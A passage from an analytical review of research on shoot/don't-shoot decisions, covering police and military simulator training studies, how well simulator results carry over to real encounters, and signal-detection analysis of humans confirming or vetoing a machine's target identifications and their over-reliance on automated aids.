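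Still, practice under fire may sometimes reduce wrongful shots. Olma and colleagues describe a study in which military personnel practiced handling their weapons under direct fire from marking cartridges. In different role-plays after the training, they were less likely to fire at an unarmed person. This is the most relevant positive result, since the training involved threat and the outcome was whom people shot. It doesn't establish that their judgment improved, because people who had become slower to shoot anyone would also shoot fewer unarmed people. One would also need to know whether they still shot armed opponents as often and as quickly.

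Making officers calmer doesn't necessarily improve their decisions either. In another study that Olma and colleagues summarize, officers learned in a classroom to regulate their mental, emotional and physical reactions. They then showed less physiological and psychological stress than a control group in three realistic scenarios, but the study didn't show that they fired fewer wrongful shots. In the Canadian apartment scenario from 2022, arousal did not predict which officers shot the bystander holding a phone, so a calmer officer might make that mistake just as often.

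### Learning where to look

Some trainers concentrate on teaching officers to look at the suspect's hands in time. The idea comes partly from comparisons of experts and novices. Martaindale (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Firearm Identification in a Dynamic Use of Force*, describes an experiment by Vickers and Lewinski in which a civilian argued with a receptionist and then spun around holding a handgun or a phone. Expert officers looked at where the object would appear before they could see it, while novices looked more at the face or the surroundings. When the object was a phone, 61.5 percent of the novices fired, compared with 18.2 percent of the experts.

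Those percentages match eight of 13 novices and two of 11 experts, so the difference is large, but the groups are too small to estimate it precisely. Li and Cui report a similar gaze pattern. In trials where elite officers correctly shot, the share of their fixations on the object rose from 18 to 71 percent. But experts differ from novices in many other ways, so teaching novices to look where experts look may not give them the experts' judgment.

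Heusler and Sutter tested this kind of teaching with German police cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*. In a 90-minute training, cadets learned how vision and attention work and why they should watch a suspect's hands and hips. They then fired live rounds at targets that became steadily more realistic, from plain shapes to life-size photographs of people holding various objects. The control group spent the same time and fired the same number of rounds in traditional speed and precision training.

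In each test before and after training, every cadet faced a filmed robbery suspect who pulled out a pistol in one scene and a harmless object, such as a passport, in another. The cadets used their service pistols with live ammunition. The published results imply the following numbers of errors.

| Training | Failed to shoot armed suspect, before → after | Shot unarmed suspect, before → after |
|---|---|---|
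| Gaze control, 35 cadets | 12 → 0 | 11 → 3 |
| Traditional, 25 cadets | 6 → 4 | 10 → 2 |

After gaze training, the cadets shot more armed suspects and fewer unarmed ones, so they had not merely become more cautious. They also fired faster at the armed suspect than before. With the log-linear correction, their pooled d′ rose from about 0.9 to 3.5, meaning they discriminated much better, while c moved from 0.04 to −0.45, suggesting that they became, if anything, readier to shoot. These estimates are rough because each cadet made only two scored decisions per test, and a perfect hit rate makes the result depend heavily on the correction.

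But wrongful shootings fell just as sharply in the control group, so nothing suggests that learning where to look caused the fall. The traditional exercises also included targets that cadets had to leave alone, which may explain the control group's improvement. Or the pretest may have taught both groups that this suspect sometimes pulls out a passport. A third group that took both tests without training would have helped to separate these explanations.

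The experiment was also too small to settle whether gaze training reduces wrongful shootings more than traditional training does. The difference between the groups' improvements has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

The benefit for armed suspects was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but this result also calls for caution. Heusler and Sutter assigned whole classes to each kind of training, four to each, but analyzed the results as if they had assigned each cadet individually. The control group started with fewer failures to shoot, so it had less room to improve. The researchers also taught the gaze group to keep the muzzle low and both eyes open, so gaze alone may not explain the difference.

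Olma and colleagues adapted this training for senior officers and randomly assigned 45 of them individually to gaze training or a control group. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The officers watched an educational video and then practiced with a gas-operated pistol. Officers with gaze training became faster at shooting armed suspects, but their decisions did not improve reliably more than the control group's. Scores in the don't-shoot scenes did not change in either group.

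That probably reflects the scenes more than the training. The cadets' suspect pointed the passport or wallet at them as if it were a weapon. The senior officers' suspects brought out a wallet to show identification or a phone to call a lawyer. The officers probably fired hardly any wrongful shots to begin with, in which case the test couldn't show whether training prevents them.

### Twenty minutes of practice at recognizing guns

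Martaindale tested an even simpler kind of training, in which 43 criminal justice students spent about 20 minutes deciding whether pictures and short videos contained a gun. They started with single objects, then saw photographs of men with an object somewhere on their bodies, and finished with videos of men turning around or drawing something from a pocket. After each answer, they learned whether they were right and could look again for as long as they liked. Another 44 students practiced the same way with vowels hidden among letters and symbols.

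The next day, after a short refresher, everyone watched ten life-size police training videos that had not appeared in the practice and called out if they saw a gun. The students who had practiced with guns made 22 errors in total, and the others made 61. Those who had practiced with guns also looked at the object sooner, after 0.39 seconds on average instead of 0.46.

The published totals combine harmless objects called guns with guns that students failed to report, so we can't calculate d′ or c from them. Better discrimination is still the most likely explanation for the fall in errors. The trained students were no slower to call out a gun, taking 0.36 seconds compared with 0.40 for the control group. Greater caution alone could explain the fall only if the control group had called about a third of the harmless objects guns and missed almost none of the real guns.

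The difference between the groups may overstate the benefit of training. The control group's error rate rose from 9 percent in the four videos before training to 14 percent in the ten videos afterward, while the rate for students who practiced with guns fell from 8 to 5 percent. The later videos may have been harder, but 20 minutes of scanning grids for vowels may also have taught the control group a poor way of searching for a gun. If so, part of the difference comes from the vowel task making that group worse.

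Recognizing an object 70 milliseconds sooner could help someone who has already begun to fire stop the shot. In the earlier example, the officer canceled his shot at the man with the phone 50 milliseconds too late, so recognizing the phone 70 milliseconds sooner would have let him stop in time. But Martaindale's students only had to speak, so the experiment does not show that they could have stopped a shot.

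None of these three trials added a device that could hurt participants, so they also don't show how well this kind of training would work under threat. In the cannon experiment, threat hardly changed where officers looked, yet it led them to shoot more surrendering suspects. Gaze training could therefore reduce errors at every level of threat without much changing how many errors threat adds.

### Learning to stop

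People who are poor at withholding responses shoot more of the people they should spare, so several researchers have tried to train this ability directly. Olma and colleagues summarize an experiment by Biggs and colleagues (2015) in which civilians practiced either withholding responses or searching for things on a screen. Both kinds of training took several sessions and became gradually harder. The group that practiced withholding responses then reduced its civilian casualties in a shooting simulation more than the other group did.

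The comparison with visual search is a strength, because both groups had something to practice and could expect to improve. But the training could have spared civilians in at least two ways. In the example with the phone, cutting the time needed to cancel a shot by 60 milliseconds would save the man's life, and so would starting every shot 60 milliseconds later. The second change would also give an armed opponent more time. The researchers did not measure how long participants took to cancel a response before and after training, so it is unclear whether they became faster at stopping.

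Olma and colleagues also describe a live-fire experiment with experienced officers, apparently the one by Hamilton and colleagues (2019). Officers did three computer tasks every day for four weeks, aimed mainly at visual processing speed, attention and inhibitory control. Their performance in live-fire exercises improved, while a control group's did not. This suggests that computer practice can improve performance with a real gun, which is a greater degree of transfer than from one computer task to another. The experiment is weaker evidence for inhibition training in particular, because the officers trained three abilities at once and any of them could have helped.

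Neither result shows that such training protects people from the effects of threat. Rovers came closer to testing this by giving stop-signal training between two sessions of a shooting task with a high-threat condition. But threat had not slowed stopping even before the training, so the training had no impairment to repair. A better test would first find a threat strong enough to slow stopping, then check whether it still did so in trained participants.

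### Practice that teaches people to expect guns

Training against opponents who shoot may teach officers to expect a gun if nearly everyone they meet in practice is armed. For someone with a d′ of 2.46 who considers both errors equally bad, the best criterion is neutral when half the people are armed, and it leads to shooting 11 percent of the unarmed people. When nine in ten are armed, the best criterion is −0.89, and it leads to shooting 37 percent of the unarmed people. An officer who kept that criterion on duty would be much more likely to shoot someone pulling out a phone.

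People usually adjust to base rates less than they should, so the actual shift would probably be smaller. Officers may also know that a training ground is unlike a street. But the New Zealand students at the doorway showed that a run of targets can strongly affect people while it lasts. The important unknown is how much of that readiness remains days or weeks later, in a different place.

The military personnel who trained under direct fire were less likely to shoot an unarmed person afterward, which is some evidence against this worry. Perhaps being shot at calmed them more than it changed their expectations. Trainers could combine realism with caution by keeping the return fire and adding many people who surrender, argue or pull out a wallet. Heusler and Sutter also warned their cadets that expecting attacks too strongly can escalate an encounter.

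Researchers could measure the side effect by training two groups with equal amounts of return fire, but with nine in ten opponents armed for one group and half for the other. Both groups would then take the same test, with a mix of armed and unarmed people, immediately and again some months later. If expectations carry over from training, the first group should shoot more unarmed people and be quicker to shoot armed ones.

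A convincing trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose each officer faced 24 surrendering suspects with the cannon on and 24 with it off, and officers' scores differed only by chance. Researchers would need about 40 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting training that eliminated the cannon's effect on wrongful shootings, and about 160 in each group if the training halved the effect. Real differences between officers would raise both numbers.

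## How far simulator results hold in real encounters

Even a large trial of training would only show what officers do in a simulator. Those results could be a good enough guide to real encounters for one purpose but not for others. A police force deciding which recruits to arm needs the people who do well in the simulator to do well on duty. Someone asking whether threat makes officers shoot more unarmed people needs the conditions that cause errors in the simulator to cause them on duty too. Someone forecasting how many people officers will wrongly shoot needs the simulator's error rates to match those on duty.

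### Whether the same people do well

Blacker and colleagues found that people who performed better in a video game also tended to perform better in a military-grade simulator. But the researchers measured overall performance by sensitivity, so good aim alone could have produced much of the correlation.

In the video game, experienced gamers shot more accurately than novices but made no fewer false alarms. Firearms experts showed a similar pattern on the military simulator. The type of simulator made no difference to false alarms either. Blacker and colleagues conclude that a video game is adequate for studying decisions. That seems reasonable for comparing groups, but similar averages don't show that a person who shoots too many civilians in the game also does so in the military simulator.

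*Examining cognition in action* reports that US soldiers' scores on laboratory tests of attentional control predicted how well they did in combat drills with replica rifles and projected targets. The drills were also artificial, so this result does not show whether the scores predict performance in real encounters.

Checking individual officers' simulator scores against real shootings would be very hard. White (2006), in *Hitting the Target (or Not)*, cites estimates that the average officer would have to work 193 years in Portland, 694 in New York City or 7,692 in Honolulu before killing a suspect. Most officers will therefore never make a fatal error to compare with their scores. It might be more practical for researchers to compare the scores with how often officers draw a gun on someone who turns out to be unarmed.

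### Whether the same conditions cause errors

In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) studied 24 US soldiers and marines in training that came closer to a real fight. Pairs of men shot at each other with non-lethal rounds. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, including about five minutes of shooting, and the average man was hit 69 times. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the men's saliva rose about sixfold.

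Immediately afterward, the men underestimated the length of the exercise by 13 minutes and the number of hits they had taken by 43. Biggs and colleagues interpret this as a loss of awareness under fire, but they had no calm condition for comparison. Anyone might lose count of 69 hits or leave the breaks for instructions and ammunition out of a time estimate. Men whose cortisol rose more underestimated more, which is better evidence that stress contributed, though the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

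Before the training, each man had cleared a building containing an armed attacker, an unarmed person who behaved aggressively and an unarmed person who was passive. All 24 shot the attacker, and seven also shot at least one of the unarmed people. Those seven later underestimated the details of the firefight by about one standard deviation more than the others. The paper reports that each standard deviation of underestimation was associated with 93 times the odds of having shot an unarmed person, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5,200. The wrongful shots also came before the firefight, so the result doesn't show that trainers could use such estimates to predict who will make this error.

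The paper reports that after the training, no one shot an unarmed person and every man still shot the attacker. This appears to be the study of training under direct fire that Olma and colleagues describe. The unchanged hit rate is some evidence that the men had not just become reluctant to shoot anyone. However, there was no control group, and the men had already taken a similar test. The paper also overstates the evidence by giving a p-value below 0.001, when an exact test on seven men who all changed in the same direction gives 0.016.

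Police records provide a more direct test of which conditions matter on duty. In *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues compared 207 shootings by Dallas police with 1,702 cases in which officers drew a gun but didn't shoot. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. The link with injury fits the idea that danger makes officers readier to shoot. But people who injure officers are often attacking them, so many of those shots may have been justified whatever the officers' criterion was.

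Officers in Dallas were less likely to shoot Black suspects than White ones, the opposite of the usual bias in the computer task. This doesn't rule out bias against Black suspects, because if officers draw their guns on Black people in less dangerous situations, a smaller share of those encounters will end in a shooting.

### Aim in training and in real shootings

The best-known comparison between training and duty is about aim. *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses on Police Recruits’ Shooting Behavior* (Giessing, Frenkel and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work for the claim that hit rates reach 90 percent in training but don't exceed 50 percent in real shootings.

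The second figure depends on the definition of hit rate. In a 2008 study of New York police, the research organization RAND calculated it as the number of rounds that struck a suspect divided by the number fired, according to PolitiFact. MEL Magazine reports that the study found hit rates of 18 percent in gunfights and 30 percent when the suspect didn't shoot back. The magazine also gives New York figures of 35 percent for 2016 and 44 percent for 2017.

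Donner and Popovich (2019), in *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, studied shootings in Dallas. Pistol Wizard's *Police Shooting Stats* reports that officers hit the suspect at least once in 54 percent of the 149 cases with one officer and one suspect. If each round has a 30 percent chance of hitting, an officer who fires three has a 66 percent chance of at least one hit, so the Dallas figure doesn't show that officers there had better aim than those in New York.

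The New York figures are consistent with the experiments in which return fire made officers' aim worse. But misses could also lead to return fire, because a suspect who isn't hit by the first shots is more able to shoot back.

Threat may also account for only part of the gap between training and duty. Giessing and colleagues sent recruits down a hallway to face first a harmless mannequin and then an instructor with a gun. The recruits scored poorly against the mannequin and not significantly worse against the instructor. Their scores were low partly because hits to the hip earned the most points, while most recruits seem to have aimed at the chest. The difference was still not significant when hits to the hip, chest and head counted equally. Because every recruit faced the mannequin first, practice may have hidden some of the effect of threat.

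All these figures describe aim, so they say nothing about how many unarmed people officers shoot.

### Why error rates differ

The rate of wrongful shootings varies widely even between simulations. Di Nota, Huhta and colleagues (2023), in *Police lethal force errors and stress physiology during video and live evaluation simulations*, observed 187 Canadian officers during their annual requalification. The officers wrongly shot in 7.6 percent of the video scenes that called for holding fire, but none did so in the live scene, even though their heart rates peaked higher there, at 127 beats per minute compared with 115 in the videos. The live scene involved a person in a mental health crisis and differed from both videos, so its content may explain the difference.

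*Heart rate of fire* found false alarms in about 20 percent of its ordinary shoot and don't-shoot scenarios but only 6 percent of those with "fluid hostility". In Baldwin and colleagues' apartment scenario, 28 percent of officers made at least one lethal-force error. These rates vary too widely for any one of them to represent what officers do on duty.

Most simulators also contain a far higher share of threats than real encounters do. Usually about half of the figures are threats, and in the police trainer that Johnson and colleagues used in 2014, perhaps 65 percent of the scenes contained one. In Dallas, Wheeler and colleagues studied cases in which an officer had drawn a gun, and only about one in nine was a shooting. *Norwegian Police Use of Firearms* (Henriksen and Kruke, 2020) reports that officers in Norway, who normally go unarmed, fired in two of 5,816 armed assignments in 2016,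 up to November. Because threats are so much more common in simulators, participants' criterion should be more liberal there than on duty.

Many tasks also make people choose between "shoot" and "don't shoot", and holding fire on an armed man counts as a miss. An officer who holds fire on duty can often still shoot a second later, and can meanwhile talk, move back or take cover. Because the decision to hold fire can often be reversed, the criterion should be more conservative on duty. The extra time should also raise d′. These advantages shrink when an attack is already under way.

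Some simulations allow limited responses besides shooting or not shooting. In *Shoot or Don’t Shoot?*, the German cadets could talk to the filmed suspect, but in the scored scenes he drew an object after about 10 or 13 seconds whatever they said.

Theory alone can't tell us whether real danger would make officers more or less ready to shoot than they are in a simulator. A bullet is much worse than a plastic pellet or a shock, which should make officers readier to shoot on duty. But a wrongful shot on duty may kill someone, which should make them less ready. If both errors became a thousand times worse, the best criterion for shooting would stay the same, because it depends on how bad the errors are relative to each other. Even a justified shot may kill a person, which reduces the value of a hit and favors holding fire.

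In *Using Monte Carlo simulations to translate military and law enforcement training results to operational metrics*, Biggs and Hirsch propose running many random computer simulations to estimate what training results would mean in operations. This could help with planning, but the estimates would still depend on how common threats were in the model and what else officers could do in it.

### Officers who waited

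Henriksen and Kruke examined 24 incidents from 2005 to 2018 in which Norwegian police fired at someone, and interviewed ten officers who had done so. In 21 incidents, the person had already attacked or was attacking when police fired. In 23, officers had first tried something milder, such as a warning or pepper spray. Norwegian rules don't require an officer to wait for an attack to begin.

Most of the interviewed officers said they had set a limit for how dangerous the situation could become before they would shoot, then let the person go well past it. Some had not wanted to shoot, while others said events had moved too fast or they had been waiting for the right moment. The median distance when they fired was five meters, within the range at which Norwegian naval special forces consider a knife attack deadly. Police hit the person at least once in 21 of the 24 incidents, and the short distance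 may have helped their aim.

In a follow-up study, *Norwegian Police Officers Experiences from Armed Confrontations*, Henriksen, Barland and Kruke (2025) interviewed 30 officers who believed they could lawfully have shot someone but had held fire. Several said they would have shot the same person in training. One reason is that officers expect to have to use the weapons instructors hand out for training. In the real confrontations, officers worried about killing the person, hitting someone else or breaking the rules, and some wanted more time to be certain. Three of the 30 people they confronted turned out to be unarmed.

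These interviews suggest that simulators can make officers look readier to shoot than they are on duty. The interviews don't show how common such restraint is, because the researchers sought out officers who had held fire. They also don't contradict the finding that threat makes people readier to shoot. An officer may be much more cautious on duty than in training and still become less cautious when frightened. Testing that would require comparing more and less dangerous encounters, but nearly all the officers in these studies believed they faced an armed person.

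In *'Gun! Gun! Gun!'* (2016), Harris, Eccles and colleagues asked skilled police officers about real events in which they could have died. The officers had coped mainly by concentrating on the problem and had adapted their decisions to the situation. Their accounts don't fit the idea that mortal danger reduces officers to reflexes. The researchers recommend training with more kinds of scenario and more variations of each.

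But officers who recall an event long afterward may make their decisions sound more deliberate than they were. People can also misremember basic facts about a shooting. One Norwegian officer remembered a long confrontation that lasted only seconds, according to the police audio log. The soldiers and marines, by contrast, remembered their exercise as shorter than it was.

### What can be carried over

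A change in criterion could carry over to real encounters even though the error rates don't. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2.46, considers both errors equally bad and uses the best criterion for the share of people who pose a lethal threat. Suppose danger then moves that criterion 0.28 standard deviations toward shooting, the size of the shift in false alarms in the cannon experiment.

| Share posing a lethal threat | Best c when calm | Others shot when calm | Others shot under threat |
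|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.25 | 16% | 24% |
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 17% |
| One in nine | +0.85 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| One in 100 | +1.87 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Threat increases wrongful shootings in every row, but the increase ranges from about eight percentage points to about a tenth of a point. Threat raises the rate by about half in the first row and more than doubles it in the last. The rates in the cannon experiment and the 55 percent increase between them therefore can't be used as forecasts for police work. In practice, the criterion would also change less between the rows, because people usually adjust too little to base rates.

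The order of conditions is more likely to hold. If a false report of a gun leads to more wrongful shootings in a simulator than no report does, it probably does so on duty too, provided officers have similar choices in both settings. But when officers can retreat, threat may make them step back instead of shoot, as the Dutch officers preferred to do when they could move. The conflicting results on race are another reason to check that several kinds of simulation produce the same order before relying on it.

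To estimate how often supervisors approve false targets, a test would need to include false identifications about as often as the machine makes them in actual use.

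## Confirming or vetoing a machine's target identification

How often a machine is wrong also determines how readily a supervisor should agree with it. When the machine flags a candidate as a target, the flag works much like a dispatcher's report of a gun. Unlike those reports, the flags all come from one system, so testers can measure its error rate in advance.

### Two detectors in sequence

Douer and Meyer model the machine and the supervisor as two detectors, each with its own d′ and criterion. The machine classifies each candidate, and the supervisor combines that classification with their own evidence. For the best results, the supervisor should use a more liberal criterion for candidates the machine labels as targets than for those it rejects, and the gap between the two criteria should be wider when the machine is better.

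Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates are real targets, and the machine flags 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. It then raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 69 percent of its flags are correct, or 2.25 for every false one. If both errors are equally bad and correct decisions carry no extra value, the payoff formula gives a β of 1/2.25, or 0.44. For a supervisor with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is therefore −0.41. At that criterion, the supervisor confirms 92 percent of the correct flags and 28 percent of the false ones.

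Confirming more than a quarter of the false flags sounds careless, but the supervisor and the machine together do better than the supervisor alone.

| Who decides | Real targets engaged, of 200 | Non-targets engaged, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 180 | 80 |
| Supervisor alone, best criterion | 124 | 36 |
| Supervisor checks the machine's flags | 166 | 22 |

If the machine flags 30 percent of non-targets in the field instead of 10, perhaps because the terrain differs from its test range, only 43 percent of its flags are right. β should then be 1.33, and the supervisor should confirm only 13 percent of the false flags. A supervisor who still believes the test results will keep confirming 28 percent of them.

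| Non-targets the machine flags | What the supervisor believes | Real targets engaged | Non-targets engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 166 | 22 |
| 10% | 30% | 145 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 145 | 30 |
| 30% | 10% | 166 | 66 |

When the supervisor overrates the machine, wrong engagements rise from 30 to 66, even though the supervisor sees as well as before. Telling the supervisor the machine's current error rate would help, but that rate is unknown.

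Douer and Meyer also measure how much the supervisor contributes. They calculate the share of the uncertainty about whether a candidate will be engaged that remains once the machine's answer is known. In their calculations, this share falls below 20 percent when the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's. In the first example above, it is 32 percent if the supervisor sees only flagged candidates.

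This measures a supervisor's influence but not the quality of their judgment, so a supervisor who tossed a coin over each flag would still score 47 percent. Douer and Meyer exclude such cases by assuming that the person is rational and knows how good the machine is. Anyone applying the measure to real supervisors would also need to check their accuracy.

### When both make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the machine's evidence and the supervisor's are independent, apart from both depending on whether the candidate is a target. Douer and Meyer say this may hold when the two use different properties, such as a radar signature for the machine and a picture for the person. It is unlikely to hold when the supervisor looks at the image the machine has just classified, for the same reason that an officer's first glance doesn't independently confirm a caller's report of a gun.

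If the random variation in the two sets of evidence had a correlation of 0.5, the supervisor would confirm about 62 percent of the false flags at the same criterion, instead of 28 percent. Of the machine's 80 false flags per 1,000 candidates, about 50 would then lead to wrong engagements, instead of 22. The supervisor could reduce this number by demanding more evidence, but would have to know how much their mistakes tend to overlap with the machine's. A second source of information, such as another camera angle, might therefore help more than a second person looking at the same picture.

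### When there is little time to look

A supervisor with less time should rely more on the machine, which also means approving more of its mistakes. If d′ grows with the square root of looking time, as in the earlier example, halving the time lowers the supervisor's d′ from 2 to 1.41. A supervisor who follows the best policy then confirms 45 percent of the false flags, or 62 percent with a quarter of the time. With no time to look, the best policy is to confirm every flag, because most flags are correct.

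A supervisor who considers both errors equally bad can therefore do best by approving flags without looking. One who thinks a wrong engagement is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target, and has no time to look, does best by rejecting every flag. Either way, the supervisor adds nothing to the machine's identification. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation that made a similar point at international talks on autonomous weapons, saying that an operator who reflexively approves the strikes a weapon recommends "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

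The time a reviewer has for each flag depends on how many flags the machine raises and how many people review them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time. That doesn't show that reviewers hurried, because a military can assign more reviewers. Judging the quality of the checks would require knowing how long each reviewer spent on a target and how often they rejected one.

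### Soldiers with imperfect identification aids

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested an aid that identifies friendly targets. Twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 meters away. Each silhouette stayed up for three to four seconds unless hit. In every run, ten silhouettes wore an enemy camouflage pattern and five wore a friendly one. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light.

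In some runs the soldiers could check a silhouette with an identification aid by pressing a switch on the rifle, and they heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The perfect version identified all five friends. The "60 percent" version identified three and gave "unknown" for the other two, as it did for the enemies. Kogler told the soldiers before each run which version they had.

The published counts give these rates:

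| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Friends shot, perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 0% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 0% |

Even the unreliable aid more than halved friendly fire overall. The soldiers failed to engage roughly one enemy in ten, with no reliable difference between conditions. They also fired about as quickly with the aid as without it, although checking a silhouette took 1.9 seconds on average.

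Kogler attributes some of the remaining friendly fire to soldiers with poor vision relying too much on the aid, but the counts don't clearly support this. No soldier shot more than two friends in any run with the 60 percent aid, which suggests that nearly all the victims were the two friends the aid had failed to recognize. If all of them were, the soldiers shot 53 percent of the unrecognized friends, only slightly more than the 46 percent of friends they shot without the aid.

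A small increase in that risk would be reasonable. Without the aid, two in three silhouettes were enemies, compared with five in six of those the 60 percent aid called "unknown", so a soldier who used the aid well should have been more willing to shoot after hearing "unknown". Soldiers may have missed this because they could easily take the label "60 percent" to mean that any answer from the aid had a 60 percent chance of being right.

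The soldiers' own reports suggest that they adjusted more to how well they could see than to how good the aid was. They said they relied much more on the aid when wearing the darkest goggles, but their reported reliance did not differ significantly between the two versions of the aid (p = 0.098). With 12 soldiers, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Kogler also describes a laboratory experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures with help from a detector. The students over-relied on the detector more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was very unreliable.

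### Labels that show the machine's uncertainty

A display could help by showing how uncertain the machine's identification is. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested this in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They ran the experiment in virtual reality with 36 US soldiers and analyzed data from 29 of them. A virtual soldier walked toward the participant from 50 or 75 meters away, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend. The participant had to classify him while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

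In every condition, a box surrounded the soldier as he approached. One condition showed only the box. The other two added a bar or a row of ten dots above it to show the machine's estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as he came closer.

The researchers found little evidence that the estimates affected the overall error rate, though they had expected accuracy to improve. The estimates did affect decisions about soldiers who started far away in unblended camouflage. With only the box, 18 percent of "enemy" answers and 38 percent of "friendly" answers were wrong, so participants were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. Both figures were 39 percent with the bar, and they were 33 and 37 percent with the dots.

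Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the machine more when the target was hard to see, and so gave up their usual caution. This fits what Kogler's soldiers reported. But a change in caution alone should have made the "friendly" answers more accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed. If half of the approaching soldiers were enemies, the percentages imply that participants mistook about 10 percent of the distant friendly soldiers for enemies with only the box, 29 percent with the dots and 39 percent with the bar. Their d′ would have fallen from about 1.2 with the box to 0.8 with the dots and 0.6 with the bar.

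The displays may therefore have misled participants. They took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so they probably often judged the distant soldiers while the machine's estimate was still poor. They seem to have relied on the machine most when it was least accurate. These figures are rough, though, because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error and the published table appears to contain misprints. A display that stayed blank until the machine was accurate enough might work better than one that showed its uncertainty from the start.

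### Changing an answer because a machine disagrees

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people worthless advice, whereas the aid in the two soldier experiments gave at least some useful information. They told participants that the task was to choose drone targets and that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally.

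A robot that had described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could keep or change their answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

| Measure | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
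| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Laboratory participants kept some of their own judgment when the robot disagreed with them. The percentages imply that they abandoned about 72 percent of their wrong answers and 53 percent of their correct ones. The online figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports that online participants were also more likely to change wrong answers, but they were right only 41 percent of the time, less than the 45 percent expected if they had changed answers regardless of whether they were correct.

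Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants might have realized the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But participants had little chance of noticing, because two independent judges who are each right 72 percent of the time will disagree in about five of 12 rounds, and the robot disagreed in six. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and someone who believes that should usually change their answer when the robot disagrees. Their mistake was to think highly of a machine whose accuracy they had never seen. The same mistake doubled the wrong engagements in the worked example.

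The advice was also better at preventing attacks than at causing them. In both experiments, participants who first answered "ally" were less likely to change their answer than those who first answered "enemy". The odds of reversing the decision about the missile were about twice as high after an "enemy" answer. A supervisor might resist a machine's advice to attack more than its advice to hold fire, although someone who sees the machine's flag first has no earlier answer to defend.

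Researchers often suggest having people decide before they see a machine's advice. Holbrook's participants did that and still changed most of the answers the robot disagreed with. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the procedure could still reduce deference to the machine, but it doesn't eliminate it.

Few of these participants are likely to have been trained to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. That is plausible, but the two groups also differ in age, education and how they were selected, so the comparison doesn't show that training made the difference. The paper also notes that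 commanders could adopt a flawed system even if no individual operator deferred to it too much.

Advice can change cadets' decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers or civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

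The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the human did, which suggests that people may defer to advice in general rather than to machines specifically. But the cadets were choosing between values, with no correct answer. Every cadet also received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds if they had simply been asked again.

### What threat would change in each arrangement

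None of these experiments put participants in danger, so we can only infer how threat would affect a supervisor by combining their results with those of the threat experiments.

In Douer and Meyer's model, a supervisor in the loop and one on the loop have the same information and make the same choice. The only difference is which option requires a button press. But the model leaves out time, and if a supervisor can act too soon or too late, it matters what happens when they do nothing.

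Threat could affect the supervisor in three ways. First, it could make flagged candidates seem more like targets, or make the supervisor accept weaker evidence that they are. Second, it could make the supervisor press the button before checking. Third, it could make the supervisor freeze until time runs out. The table applies each change to the 80 false flags in the first example. The cut-off shift of 0.28 is taken from the cannon experiment, and the 10 percent figures are invented.

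| Change under threat | Wrong engagements, in the loop | Wrong engagements, on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 |
| Cut-off 0.28 lower | 30 | 30 |
| Presses without checking in 10% of cases | 28 | 20 |
| Freezes in 10% of cases | 20 | 28 |
| Lower cut-off and presses without checking | 35 | 27 |

For a supervisor in the loop, who must confirm each attack, seeing threats too readily and acting too quickly both lead to wrong engagements, as they did for officers with a gun. For a supervisor on the loop, who can veto an attack, seeing a threat too readily lets the attack continue, but acting too quickly stops it. Haste is therefore safer for non-targets here, but not for the people the weapon is protecting, because the same hasty vetoes would also stop about 17 of the 166 attacks on real targets.

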